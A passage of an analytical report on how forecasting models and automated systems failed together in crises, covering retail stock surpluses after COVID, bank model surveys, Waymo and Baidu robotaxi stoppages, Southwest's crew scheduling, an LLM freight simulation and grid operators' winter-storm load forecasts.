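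Slow shipping can create surplus stock even if the demand forecast is right. With a two-week delivery time and a weekly review, the shop's target is 300 units. If deliveries start to take eight weeks, the target rises to 900 and the shop places a one-off order for 600 more. When shipping returns to normal, the target falls back to 300, and the shop has six weeks of surplus stock on hand or on order. *Operational Research* cites work that identifies the forecasting of delivery times as an important cause of the bullwhip effect. Many importers faced longer delivery times at once, so they would have built up and discovered this surplus at the same time as each other.

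Managers' choices probably mattered too. Seifert and Isaksson, in *Supply chain*, write that supply chain managers responded to the rebound in demand by double-ordering and overstocking. Managers had been warned about changing demand and overstocking. In June 2021, Supply Chain Digest relayed advice that consumers were already moving away from home entertainment and exercise equipment, and that companies should look closely at any sharp rise in demand. In January 2022, SupplyChainBrain's *Inventory 'Bullwhip' Risk Emerges in Latest U.S. Logistics Index* reported that the rush to stockpile might leave companies with too much stock. These warnings are clearer in hindsight than they were to buyers who had just had a year of empty shelves.

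Learned forecasts may have contributed through the opposite of the 2020 problem. In 2020 the models had no lockdown in their data, but by late 2021 much of their recent data came from the boom. A model trained on those two years would tend to forecast as if boom demand were normal. Instacart's remedy of fresher data doesn't help much here either, because Instacart predicts what will be on a shelf within hours, whereas a retailer that imports garden furniture has to order months before it learns how spring sales are going.

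It isn't clear how much each of the three causes contributed, but precautionary ordering or shipping delays alone could have produced a surplus even if no demand model had failed. A retailer could find out by comparing its model's original forecast with sales, the quantity its buyers ordered with the quantity the model recommended, and the actual arrival dates with the promised ones.

### What banks and managers told surveyors

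Surveys cover more firms than interviews do, and they include firms whose models worked. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports the most careful one, a voluntary Bank of England survey from August 2020. It covers 17 UK banks and nine foreign banks operating in the UK, which together hold about 88% of UK bank assets. Six insurers also replied, but the researchers left them out because the sample was too small.

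About 35% of the 26 banks reported that the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine learning models. Bholat and colleagues attribute this to large movements in the economy, such as rising unemployment and pauses in mortgage payments, and note that traditional models also needed recalibrating. Half the banks now considered machine learning and data science more important to their future, and none considered them less important.

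The survey behind the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) asked banks whether the effect on their models was small or large, but didn't ask for error rates. The paper acknowledges that the answers don't show how much the affected models matter to a bank's business. They also don't show whether the banks' models erred in the same direction. A credit model could be too pessimistic, because payment pauses kept people out of default, or too optimistic about a borrower whose employer was about to close.

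Bholat and colleagues note that smaller banks were making more use of outside suppliers, and warn that if many banks bought the same model, they could all act alike and put the financial system at risk. They give no example of this monoculture problem actually happening. Banks can also act alike without sharing a model. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that several banks responded to the lack of valid data by requiring much higher credit scores for mortgages. JPMorgan Chase raised its minimum to 700 and asked for a down payment of at least 20%.

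McKinsey's *Global survey* (2020) is larger and covers more industries. It ran from 9 to 19 June 2020 and had 2,395 respondents, 1,151 of them at organisations that used AI. Respondents at organisations that used more AI were more likely to have seen models misperform. Among "high performers", which owed at least a fifth of their 2019 operating profit to AI, 32% reported misperformance in marketing and sales, 21% in product development and 19% in service operations.

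The heaviest users did not necessarily have the worst models. If each model independently has a 5% chance of failing noticeably, a company with two models has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one failure, and a company with twenty has a 64% chance. High performers were also more likely to be checking for failures, since 53% of them tracked how their models performed, against 29% of other respondents. The percentages for high performers come from a small sample. Only 81 of them answered the survey's question on investment, and 32% of 81 is about 26 people.

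Neither survey provides much evidence about reorder models. The Bank of England surveyed no retailers, and only 9% of McKinsey's respondents worked at organisations that used AI to manage inventory and parts.

### A consultancy's case for machine learning

*Machine Learning Has Revolutionized Forecasting During COVID-19*, an article by the consultancy Oliver Wyman, claims that machine learning's advantage over statistical systems grew during the pandemic. Before it, machine learning demand forecasts were typically 15% more accurate, and the article says that figure then rose to about 40%. Oliver Wyman had a commercial interest in the result, since the figures come from its own client projects and the article urges executives to adopt the approach. It doesn't publish the underlying forecast errors.

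Even if the figures are right, a bigger lead doesn't mean that the machine learning forecasts were good. Suppose the average error before the pandemic was 20% for the statistical system and 17% for machine learning, which is 15% lower. If the errors then rose to 60% and 36%, the machine learning error would be 40% lower, even though it had more than doubled. Both systems could have failed on the same days while the gap widened.

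In Oliver Wyman's main example, a retailer that sells to businesses, machine learning gave the better forecast for 71% of 28,000 products, but not for the other 8,100 or so. Its speed advantage also depends on which statistical method it is compared with. According to the article, planners with statistical systems often wait several months for enough sales results, while machine learning picks up a change in retail trends in three to four weeks. But a four-week moving average, a simple statistical method, also fully reflects a change after four weeks.

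This seems to conflict with MIT Sloan Management Review's interviews, in which companies described dropping machine learning for such averages. Timing may explain most of the difference. Oliver Wyman concedes that no method, including machine learning, could produce reliable forecasts at first, and that many planners adjusted theirs by hand. *Forecasting Sales Profiles of Products in an Exceptional Context* shows why the early weeks are so hard to forecast. Its model had learned from 2019 sales, and the researchers corrected it for lockdown using online sales from weeks 13 to 17, so the correction could only improve forecasts from week 18 onwards.

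*Machine learning-based sales forecasting during crises*, a study of a Turkish women's clothing retailer, gives another reason to distrust a single figure for machine learning's advantage. Gradient boosting, CatBoost and LightGBM all build a forecast from many small decision trees. The first two were among the best methods for predicting the retailer's sales, but LightGBM was among the weaker ones, possibly because the dataset was small.

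Oliver Wyman also reports that the business retailer could cut its inventory by about half. That would free a lot of money, and in ordinary years better forecasts may well justify it. But retailers rely on stock when their forecasts are wrong. If many of them halve it because their models do well in ordinary weeks, they will all have less to fall back on when the models fail together. Rees and Rungcharoenkitkul make a similar point about lean supply chains, which were efficient in normal times but spread the shock in the pandemic.

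### The error rates nobody published

Press accounts favour failures because a model that kept working in March 2020 was not very newsworthy. Heaven included Featurespace, whose model kept working, but presented this as a surprise. The press can also miss failures, because a company whose system failed badly has good reason to decline an interview. There is no list of all the companies that used such models, so a failure rate can't be calculated from press reports.

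*Daily surgery caseload prediction* gives the monthly mean absolute percentage error of one hospital's demand model in 2020. It was 12% in January, 9% in February, 21% in March, 59% in April, 17% in May and 10% in June. The error peaked in April because a lockdown and limits on elective surgery cut the number of operations, and it was back to normal by June. None of the retail accounts from 2020 has enough data to trace a model's failure and recovery in this way, though Instacart's three percentages come closest.

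Even a dozen records like the hospital's would not show whether retailers failed together, because they give only the average size of the errors each month, not their direction. Testing this would require signed errors from several retailers for the same product in the same weeks, calculated from the forecasts before staff changed them. Large wholesalers have something close to this, since many shops send them orders for the same product every week. But their records contain only the orders, so a surge could come from the shops' models or from the staff who overruled them.

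## Evidence from routing, crew scheduling and driverless fleets

People have much less time to catch errors from models that direct movement than from models that order stock, where a shop's buyer can cancel a strange order before the wholesaler packs it. A driver takes a turn seconds after the app suggests it, and a driverless car refers a decision to a person only when its software registers uncertainty. Failures are visible on the street, but the companies publish few of the predictions behind them.

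### Travel times when traffic halved

Google Maps predicts travel times from live location data and a record of past traffic. Live data gives the current speed on a road, but a driver may not reach that road for another 50 minutes, so Google Maps also uses past patterns to predict what the speed will be by then (Lau 2020, *Google Maps 101*). One Californian freeway, for example, typically moves at 65 mph between 6 and 7 a.m. but at 15–20 mph in the late afternoon. According to Google's developer documentation, predictions for short routes depend mostly on live data, while predictions for the far end of a long route and for roads with few live signals depend more on history.

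Worldwide traffic fell by up to 50% when the lockdowns began in early 2020, and the old patterns became misleading. Google changed its models to favour data from the past two to four weeks over older data. As with Instacart's shorter training window, this means relying on less data, since four weeks contain only four Friday evenings for each road.

An outdated traffic pattern matters most when it changes the route. Suppose a motorway normally takes 40 minutes on a Friday evening and a back road takes 32. In lockdown the motorway takes 22 minutes and the back road 30. A model that still predicts the usual jam sends the driver down the back road, which takes eight minutes longer. Live data would correct this mistake on nearby roads. Load models lack that advantage because their forecasts are used to commit power plants a day ahead.

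It isn't clear how large Google's errors were before the change. Lau announced it in September 2020, about half a year after the first lockdowns, and gives no error rates for those months. Lau says predictions have been accurate for over 97% of trips but doesn't define "accurate".

### Empty streets near a fire

A navigation app can endanger drivers by sending them down a road that is empty because people have fled. During the Skirball Fire in December 2017, the Los Angeles Times reported that the city's police had asked drivers to avoid navigation apps, which were apparently steering people away from jams and onto clear streets in burning neighbourhoods.

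The police warning is on record, but it doesn't establish how many drivers an app misdirected or whether anyone had reported those streets closed. The mechanism is still plausible. Software that minimises travel time will favour an empty street, and if few phones are moving there, it will estimate the travel time from past data for ordinary days. That estimate might be correct, but the software has no information that the street is unsafe.

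Lau writes that Google gets that information from local governments and drivers' incident reports, and uses both when mudslides or snowstorms change a road's condition. Retraining the traffic model wouldn't help if a closure reached the app an hour late. Rival apps that rely on the same local authority for closures could make the same error at the same time, even with entirely different traffic models.

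### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

The best-documented failure of a driverless fleet happened on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had hundreds of cars in the area.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases it also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. The workers answer questions but do not drive the cars, and the car can accept or reject their advice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days after the power cut, explains that the company adopted these checks out of caution when its service was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

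According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator, the company detected the first dark traffic signals around noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars sat at dark intersections waiting for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

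Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, and after more than 96% of these the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, more than three quarters of the crossings would not have involved a long stop.

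Those figures make the backlog a little puzzling. Seven thousand crossings in 11 hours is about 11 a minute. If each had needed a minute of a remote worker's time, 11 workers could have kept up on average. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Staffing may have been different in December, and the same people served other cities. But the backlog probably also required a sharp evening peak, repeated requests from the same cars or unusually slow answers. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which could have slowed the exchange. Waymo's filing mentions only the number of requests.

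A driverless fleet can share a few remote workers among many cars, much as a grid shares its reserves, as long as the cars don't all need help at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help 1% of the time. If the needs are independent, about ten cars need help at any moment and rarely more than 20, so 30 workers seem like enough. If a blackout raises the share to 10%, about 100 cars need help at once and 70 of them have to wait, even if each request is reasonable.

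Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar distinction when he told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems mostly right, because the software recognised most of the dark signals and had a rule for them. But the cars sent the requests because they were uncertain, so the model and the staffing can't be separated completely.

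### The city's account

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new rides, but cars stayed on the streets because Waymo let trips in progress continue and the remaining cars still had to park or return to a depot.

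A stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a call, delaying it by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine, and firefighters at the burning substation had to move a third Waymo to make room for more crews. In seven of the reported incidents, Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes.

When the city's dispatchers tried to get the cars moved, they called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline and the remote confirmations were separate services, but both became overloaded during the same event.

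Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had to move its cars themselves, while the city documented at least four. The city believes its count of incidents is far too low because staff were busy with the emergency, but acknowledges that it can't easily separate the effect of the stalled cars from that of the power cut. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, which summarised a hearing on the events in March 2026, reports that Waymo declined to tell the city how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic. That figure would be the most useful one for determining how much harm the cars added.

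### What Waymo changed

Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that its staff can react sooner. It can now also mark a whole region as without power, which should reduce requests because cars will have less need to confirm that a dark signal is really out. Waymo told the March hearing that it had given hotline staff more training and introduced a way to rank urgent problems.

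The regional marker deals with the cause of the queue more directly than extra staff would. But it is a new input that every car shares, so if Waymo marks the wrong area or removes the marker too early, all the cars there will have the wrong information at the same time.

In May 2026 the state regulator asked Waymo for more detail on its procedures for major disruptions, and that August approved the company's expansion. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records a protest from San Diego's transit operator, which feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys. Staff ruled that the protest was outside the decision's scope, partly because another state agency oversees the cars' safety on the road. The approval is therefore not evidence that the changes work in a blackout.

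### Why copies of one model are the limiting case

Two grid operators with separately built models can still miss on the same difficult day, as Eckhardt and Lee's formula shows. A fleet goes further, because its cars run copies of one model. If that model fails on some input, every copy that receives the same input fails too, apart from any randomness in the software. The chance that two copies both fail is then simply the chance that one does:

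*P(both copies fail) = E[θ]*

The probability that two separately built models both fail is E[θ²], which is lower than the failure rate of a single model whenever some models would have handled a case that others miss. In the theory section's example, two separately built models both miss on 0.65% of days, and five all miss on 0.33%. Identical copies under the same conditions all miss on 1.79% of days, the same rate as a single model, however many copies there are.

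In practice, cars running the same model receive different inputs. One may reach a dark traffic signal on an empty street and another behind a bus, which helps to explain why most crossings in San Francisco went well while some cars stalled. Sharing a model also lets a company correct every car with one update once it finds a fault, whereas five companies with five models would each have to find their own faults.

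The cars can also make each other's problems worse. Stanford CIS, the law school's centre for internet and society, points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, someone has to decide which car moves first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff handle each car in isolation.

### Mass stoppages in 2026

A more sudden stoppage happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. At least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads, according to a traffic officer quoted by Reuters (2026). Some stood on elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Police reported no injuries. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that China then suspended new robotaxi licences.

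The cause is less certain. Police blamed a "system failure". A passenger interviewed in Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* heard an automated message in the car about a "network issue". EVMagz cites unnamed industry insiders who suggest that a built-in safety response may have stopped the cars, but this is weak evidence. The stoppage is a clear example of common-mode failure. None of these reports connects it to unusual weather or traffic, so there is no good reason to count it as a learned model failing outside its training data.

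Waymo had further trouble in San Francisco on 4 July. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* describes cars stuck near the Presidio, a large park by the Golden Gate Bridge. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that some ran out of charge and blocked traffic. Heavy traffic was foreseeable because the date of the fireworks was known. Empty batteries are a physical failure, but a better forecast of the congestion might have led Waymo to send fewer cars or charge them more fully.

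In November the company acted earlier, tracking an approaching storm, reducing its fleet in advance and pausing its Bay Area service at around 11 a.m. on the 18th, when streets flooded. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists one car blocking a flooded intersection and another disabled elsewhere. That is far fewer cars than in December 2025, but a forecast flood is easier to handle than a sudden blackout, so the comparison doesn't show that the December fixes worked.

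In all of these events the stopped cars belonged to one company, so the events show how a single fleet fails together and are only indirect evidence of how separate operators would fare. Two robotaxi companies with different software could still both have cars stall in a blackout if the cars wait for remote help and each company has only enough staff to handle a few requests at once.

### Southwest's crew scheduling

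Software that has learned nothing from past data can also fail in an extreme event. Winter Storm Elliott, for which many grid operators' forecasts were too low, disrupted most US airlines in December 2022. Southwest Airlines cancelled about 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers, according to the US Department of Transportation, while the other airlines largely recovered within days.

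Southwest reassigned crews with an optimiser, a program that searches for the best arrangement that satisfies fixed rules. For example, a pilot must be in the right city and within the legal limit on working hours. These rules are not learned from data on past winters. The program needs the current location of every crew and enough time to find an answer before the situation changes.

The storm caused changes faster than the airline could process them. Each cancelled flight left a crew in the wrong place for its next flight, and employees waited on the phone for hours to report where they were. The software calculated schedules from outdated positions, and these could be useless by the time they were ready, so staff had to match crews to flights by hand.

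More years of weather data would not have corrected this. Other airlines faced the same storm and most of them recovered, so it was not a joint failure of several airlines' software. It resembles the Waymo stoppage in that both companies had a process that could handle a normal number of exceptions but fell behind when one event produced thousands. An investigator who saw only the cancelled flights or the stalled cars could easily mistake such a backlog for a prediction error.

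### Agreement in a simulated freight market

Waymo's cars waited for the same remote staff, and drivers using the same app can crowd onto the same side street. In both cases, a decision may be reasonable on its own but harmful when many vehicles make it at once. *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, the July 2026 simulation mentioned in the theory section, tests what happens when language models choose freight carriers.

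In a simulation, 50 shippers each had one load to send per day for 30 days, and 20 carriers competed for the work. A language model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google ranked three carriers for each load. If the first carrier was full, the load went to the second, and if that was also full, to the third. Carriers raised prices when demand exceeded their capacity and cut them when they had space.

In the standard setting, which used OpenAI's model, the three most popular carriers received an average of 79% of shippers' first choices on the first day. When the researchers gave models from all three companies the same set of carriers, every model had the same favourite. In the set of carriers that the paper describes in detail, the favourite was cheap and reliable, so preferring it wasn't a shared error in the usual sense, but it couldn't carry everyone's freight.

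Much of the agreement then disappeared, as full carriers turned loads away and rising prices sent shippers elsewhere. The top three carriers' share fell to about 42% by the end of the month, still well above the 18% that random choices would produce. When the researchers made prices react more slowly, the favourite lost its lead later but ended up with about the same share, so the capacity limits accounted for most of the correction. The correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 units and halved the shippers' gains from trade.

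The researchers also tested an extreme form of monoculture, in which every shipper ranked carriers by one fixed formula. When shippers could see all 20 carriers, they found carriers for only 23% of loads, compared with about 90% for the language models. Small differences in the agents' preferences and choices evidently led to many more matches.

Mixing models from the three companies helped little, if at all. The top three carriers' share was 41%, against 46% in the comparison runs, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with five runs. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity reduced the share to 29% and doubled the shippers' gains, because agents with this information switched to other carriers before a nearly full one turned them away.

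The first-day agreement is probably close to a worst case, since all the shippers had the same instructions apart from their stated priorities, and real firms would build their agents differently. But demand stayed steady in the simulation, and no carrier went out of business or lost its trucks to a storm. In an emergency that removed half the capacity, a load's second and third choices might be full as well, and the rule that spread demand in the simulation would have far fewer alternatives to use.

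## What operators changed, and what the changes cost and achieved

Since Uri, North American grid operators have added weather data, bought extra forecasts, scheduled plants earlier and protected equipment against cold. Severe cold returned in January of 2024, 2025 and 2026, and no operator had to order load shedding on the scale of Uri or Elliott. These results are some evidence of what went wrong in 2021 and 2022, but operators changed so much at once that it is hard to credit any single measure.

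### More cold days in the data

Some changes address the shared gap in past data. ERCOT publishes forecasts of 2026 load using the weather of each year from 1980 to 2024, whereas its assessment before Uri used 15 years of weather. The longer record includes the freezes of 1983 and 1989 and Uri itself, but the model still has to learn from recent load how demand now responds to such cold. New York's grid operator now also plans for a winter peak with a 1% chance of being exceeded, a much more extreme case than the usual 10%.

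Operators also changed their day-ahead models. FERC and NERC's *January 2025 Arctic Events* (2025), a joint review based on data and interviews from ten operators, describes the main additions. One operator in the Southeast added wind speed to its load models, and its error at the peak fell from 4.7% in Elliott to 1.69% in Winter Storm Heather (January 2024) and 0.5% in Winter Storm Enzo (January 2025). An operator in the Carolinas began feeding live weather readings into its models, and its peak error fell from 10% in Elliott to less than 0.5%. ISO-NE now uses weather data from 23 places in New England and forecasts more of its zones separately. The review mentions no operator that models electric heating explicitly or gives extreme days extra weight in training.

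Those are large improvements, but January 2025 was an easier test. At weather stations in the Southeast, the steepest 12-hour temperature drop averaged 35°F during Elliott and 18°F in the worst of the 2025 storms. Operators typically made their largest under-forecasts early in each storm, while the weather was still getting worse. Demand peaked between 21 and 24 January, after several cold mornings that month had already provided recent data for the models and experience for staff. Each operator also has only one peak per storm, and an error of 0.5% at a single hour is partly luck.

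### More than one forecast

After Elliott, ERCOT planned to seek bids from another vendor for a backup load forecast, according to S&P Global. By January 2025, ERCOT was using four weather forecasting models. SPP had two load-forecast vendors, and ISO-NE had 14 load models from several vendors. Models can fail together because they share a weather forecast or a supplier, and these measures address both causes.

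Two years before Uri, ERCOT's *Load Forecasting Overview* (2019) already listed seven load models for the coming week, but ERCOT still forecast too little load in Elliott. Extra weather forecasts may have been more useful than extra load models. According to ERCOT's *December 2022 Cold Weather Operations Public Report* (2023), the vendors' weather forecasts changed significantly from one run to the next before Elliott. An operator that sees forecasts change like this, or disagree with each other, at least knows to hold more in reserve.

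It isn't clear that blending lowers errors on the worst days. The best evidence is the French lockdown backtest, in which a blend beat every individual model. Reviews of winter storms give each operator's final forecast but not the forecasts that went into it. Monthly averages obscure errors on the worst days. Smith and Kimmel (2026), in *System Operations Report*, put PJM's average peak error for January 2026 at 1.87%, although the month included a miss of almost 8%.

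PJM's mix of weather vendors didn't prevent its error during Fern, and a fifth or sixth weather forecast contains no information about school closures. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, blending helps only if different days are difficult for different methods, and a day with an unannounced closure is difficult for all of them.

### What forecasters add by hand

The Southeastern operators credited their better forecasts more to staff experience than to any change in the models. Many companies have also brought meteorologists into their forecasting, and New York's forecasters adjust their numbers in real time. These are the operators' own explanations, and checking them would require the forecasts from before and after staff changed them, for every storm and not only the ones that went well.

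According to PJM's account of Winter Storm Elliott, its staff raised the model's peak forecast for 23 December 2022, closing about a fifth of the gap between that forecast and the actual peak. This is consistent with staff knowing that the model's forecast would be too low but having no better estimate of by how much.

Operators don't always correct for a problem they have seen before. PJM's largest daily peak forecast error in January 2025 was 3.54%, on the Martin Luther King Jr. holiday, which PJM attributed to altered behaviour and partial closures of schools and businesses. A year later, closures contributed to a much larger error. PJM is now looking for ways to include closures in its forecasts, but the effect of closing a school district is hard to estimate in megawatts, even when the closure is announced in time.

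### Committing plants before the storm

PJM's most expensive change was to stop relying on day-ahead forecasts for part of its gas fleet. Because gas for a weekend is easiest to buy by Friday morning, PJM finalized its list of gas plants for 10 a.m. Saturday to 10 a.m. Tuesday at 9 a.m. on Friday 23 January 2026. Demand was forecast to peak at 147,300 MW at 8 a.m. on Tuesday, two hours before that period ended.

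Committing a plant early makes it more likely to have fuel, but the decision depends on a load forecast made several days ahead, when errors are usually larger. The decision is also hard to reverse. Some owners told PJM that their plants would have to run for 72 hours straight, because pipelines required steady use and the owners had to buy gas for the whole period.

If the market price doesn't cover the costs of a plant that PJM ordered to run, PJM pays the difference and charges market participants for it. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026), reports in a presentation also called *Winter Storm Fern* that these payments and related compensation came to $805 million in the ten days from 24 January. That is about $27 for each megawatt-hour of load, on top of an average real-time price of $290. Nearly all of the money went to gas plants, and 61 units received almost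 two thirds of it.

Of those 61 units, 51 were around Chicago, and they received $247 million. FactSet, a financial data company, reports that the real-time price in Chicago fell as low as −$315 per megawatt-hour that week, so generators were paying to deliver power. The company suggests that strong wind and plants that stayed on created a local surplus, which transmission limits kept from reaching the rest of PJM. Some of the $247 million probably paid for power that could not reach where it was needed.

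The load forecast's share of the bill is uncertain. By PJM's figures, 46% of the payments up to 1 February were for 27 and 28 January, when the forecast was furthest above actual load. When too many plants are running, prices fall and more plants need compensation. But gas at some eastern trading points cost well over $100 per million British thermal units, many times the usual price. PJM would also have committed some plants early even with a perfect load forecast, because it doubted that they could get fuel later.

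New York's grid operator similarly had to call on extra plants shortly after its day-ahead market closed, because the gas system had so little flexibility (NYISO, 2026). FERC's *Winter Assessment 2025-2026* (2025) had already noted that make-up payments had risen significantly in recent winters because of extreme weather or operators' precautions.

### Whether it was worth $805 million

Monitoring Analytics credits PJM's precautions with cutting fuel-related outages from about 9,500 MW at the worst point of Elliott to about 1,600 MW in Fern. This explanation is plausible because many plants could not get gas during Elliott when PJM called on them at short notice.

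Gas was also much easier to find in 2026. Appalachian production fell by about 5% in Fern and about 30% in Elliott. PJM thinks producers have protected their wells better since Elliott. The cold was milder too, with the lowest effective temperature across PJM's area at 0°F in Fern and −7°F in Elliott. An order to buy gas on Friday can't help if the wells are frozen, so the producers and the weather account for part of the improvement.

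PJM committed no gas-only plants early for a cold spell the week before Fern, although it fell on a holiday weekend, and served a peak of about 135,000 MW without significant trouble. This suggests that early commitment is unnecessary in ordinary cold. But that spell was shorter and milder than Fern, with almost no loss of gas production, so it doesn't show what would have happened in Fern without early commitment.

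Multiplying each utility's largest load shedding in Elliott by its total duration gives a crude estimate of at most about 31,000 megawatt-hours of lost supply. If each lost megawatt-hour costs customers $10,000 (a figure chosen for illustration), the load shedding cost them at most about $310 million. On that assumption, $805 million is too much to pay to avoid another Elliott but well worth paying to avoid another Uri, and PJM couldn't know in advance which of these it was insuring against.

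The market monitor blames PJM's rules for the expense. Owners of plants that need 48 hours to start, or that can't start below 10°F, still receive payments for being available in an emergency. The monitor proposes that PJM either accept early commitment and document how it does it, or require such plants to start within the day-ahead timetable or already be running when it issues an alert. PJM and some market participants would prefer to build the cost of precautions into market prices. The monitor roughly estimates that raising energy and reserve prices by $200 during Fern would have cut make-up payments by about $300 million but raised energy costs by $5.9 billion, because every buyer pays the higher price.

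### What the joint reviews credit

FERC and NERC credit the grid's performance in January 2025 to better-protected plants, early scheduling, transfers between regions, more contact with gas companies and improved load forecasting. Several of these measures address the fourth route to joint failure, in which one operator's shortage spreads to its neighbours. Operators in the Southeast began holding calls with other regions five days before each storm. TVA, which lost imports during Elliott, has since reserved firm space on transmission lines. PJM was exporting 7,650 MW, about four times its winter average, at its own record peak on 22 January 2025.

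The next joint review, FERC's *System Performance Review of the Winter 2026 Arctic Cold Period*, followed in September 2026. In its announcement, FERC again credits preparation, early commitment and lessons from earlier storms. It also credits federal emergency orders and NERC's cold-weather standards for power plants. In PJM, 39 units used an emergency order to exceed their permit limits, mostly on pollution or running hours. Howland (2026), in *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*, reports that transfers between regions also played a key role. FERC's announcement mentions load forecasting only as something that still needs to improve.

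NERC's president, Jim Robb, said that the winter had brought the system "close to the edge". NERC's standards for plants rest partly on reports from their owners. In NERC's *2025–2026 Winter Reliability Assessment* (2025), owners of 99% of winter capacity in the continental US report that their plants can run at the extreme cold temperature calculated for their site. This is only partly reassuring, because most of the units that froze during Uri did so at temperatures their owners had said they could withstand.

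### Were forecasts the main problem?

If low load forecasts had been the main cause of the blackouts, storms with large under-forecasts should have had blackouts. The table gives the largest day-ahead under-forecast by any single operator in each storm.

| Storm | Largest under-forecast | Load shedding (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Uri, February 2021 | 11.8% | 23,418 |
| Elliott, December 2022 | 12.5% | 5,400 |
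| Gerri and Heather, January 2024 | 14% | 0 |
| January 2025 storms | 9.2% | 0 |

The 2024 storms had the largest under-forecast of the four, but FERC staff reported that operators ordered no load shedding. That under-forecast may come from an operator with plenty of spare power, or from a day that wasn't critical, so the table isn't enough to rank the causes. It does show that operators can avoid shedding load in a storm even when a forecast somewhere on the grid is very poor.

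PJM had enough power during Fern in 2026 even though its forecasts were far off. This adds less support than it seems to, because the forecasts were too high and so led PJM to prepare more plants than it needed. An under-forecast of the same size would have been a harder test.

The plant records are stronger evidence. Equipment failures in PJM peaked at about 28,000 MW during Elliott and 18,000 MW during Fern. Including the fall in fuel-related outages, the improvement was almost 18,000 MW if both kinds of outage peaked at the same time in each storm. That is twice PJM's load forecast error on 23 December 2022. In January 2025, unplanned outages across the eastern grid peaked at about 57,000 MW, compared with 90,500 MW during Elliott in just the part of the grid it hit hardest. Better forecasts may have helped operators prepare, but fewer plant failures and more fuel account for most of the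 added safety margin.

Those 18,000 MW of equipment failures are also the largest remaining problem. Mechanical and electrical faults caused 54% of the outages with a known cause in January 2025, and freezing caused 18%. NERC found in November 2026 that most plants were ready for extreme cold, but Robb still saw serious risks for the winter (Walton, 2026, *Most generators prepared for extreme cold, but risks remain*).

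### An error in the other direction

In November 2025, NERC warned grid operators that short-term forecasts may underestimate load in extreme cold and advised them to be ready to act early. Winter Storm Elliott had given it good grounds for this advice. MISO also described a "consistent under-forecast bias" in its seasonal forecasts, in slides that a group of Public Interest Organizations filed with the Department of Energy. In January 2026, however, PJM and ERCOT both overestimated load.

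ERCOT's *System Operations Update* (2026) gives a forecast peak of 84,500 MW for Fern, about 5,000 MW above the actual peak of February 2025. ERCOT attributes the difference to growth and colder weather. PJM similarly justified its forecast by comparing it with its record from the previous winter. Both forecasts were too high on 26 and 27 January, so at least these two operators shared an error.

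A common habit of deliberately planning high could produce this pattern, but missing information explains the errors at least as well. PJM took what FERC and NERC call a risk-based approach to its load forecast in January 2025, and over-forecast for a few hours as a result. In the Southeast, the operator that under-forecast load during Elliott and Heather slightly over-forecast it during Enzo. But ERCOT and PJM both attribute part of their errors during Fern to closures, and ERCOT also says that oil and gas producers used less power than expected.

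New York's winter peak was 24,317 MW, close to the 24,200 MW it had forecast for a normal winter. ISO New England's *Winter 2025/2026 recap* (2026) also reports a peak slightly above its forecast for normal conditions. These are seasonal forecasts, so their accuracy doesn't show whether either operator planned for too much demand the day before a storm.

Overestimating demand is usually safer than underestimating it, but less so if every operator does it at once and they all need the same fuel. Covering PJM's overestimate of 27 January for a whole day with gas plants of typical efficiency would take roughly two billion cubic feet of gas, about the amount of Appalachian production lost each day during Fern. If several operators made errors of that size together, they could create part of the shortage they were preparing for. Caution can also keep plants out of use. PJM held back about 5,000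 MW of oil-fired plants that were low on fuel to save them for later peaks, but the highest of those peaks did not occur.

NERC advises operators to expect forecast error and prepare for it, which they can do by holding more reserves, without raising the forecast. MISO uses a model to estimate how uncertain its forecast is, and raises its short-term reserve requirement when the uncertainty grows. This keeps the safety margin separate from the forecast. An operator that adds the margin to its forecast will find it hard to tell from its error record whether its model has improved.
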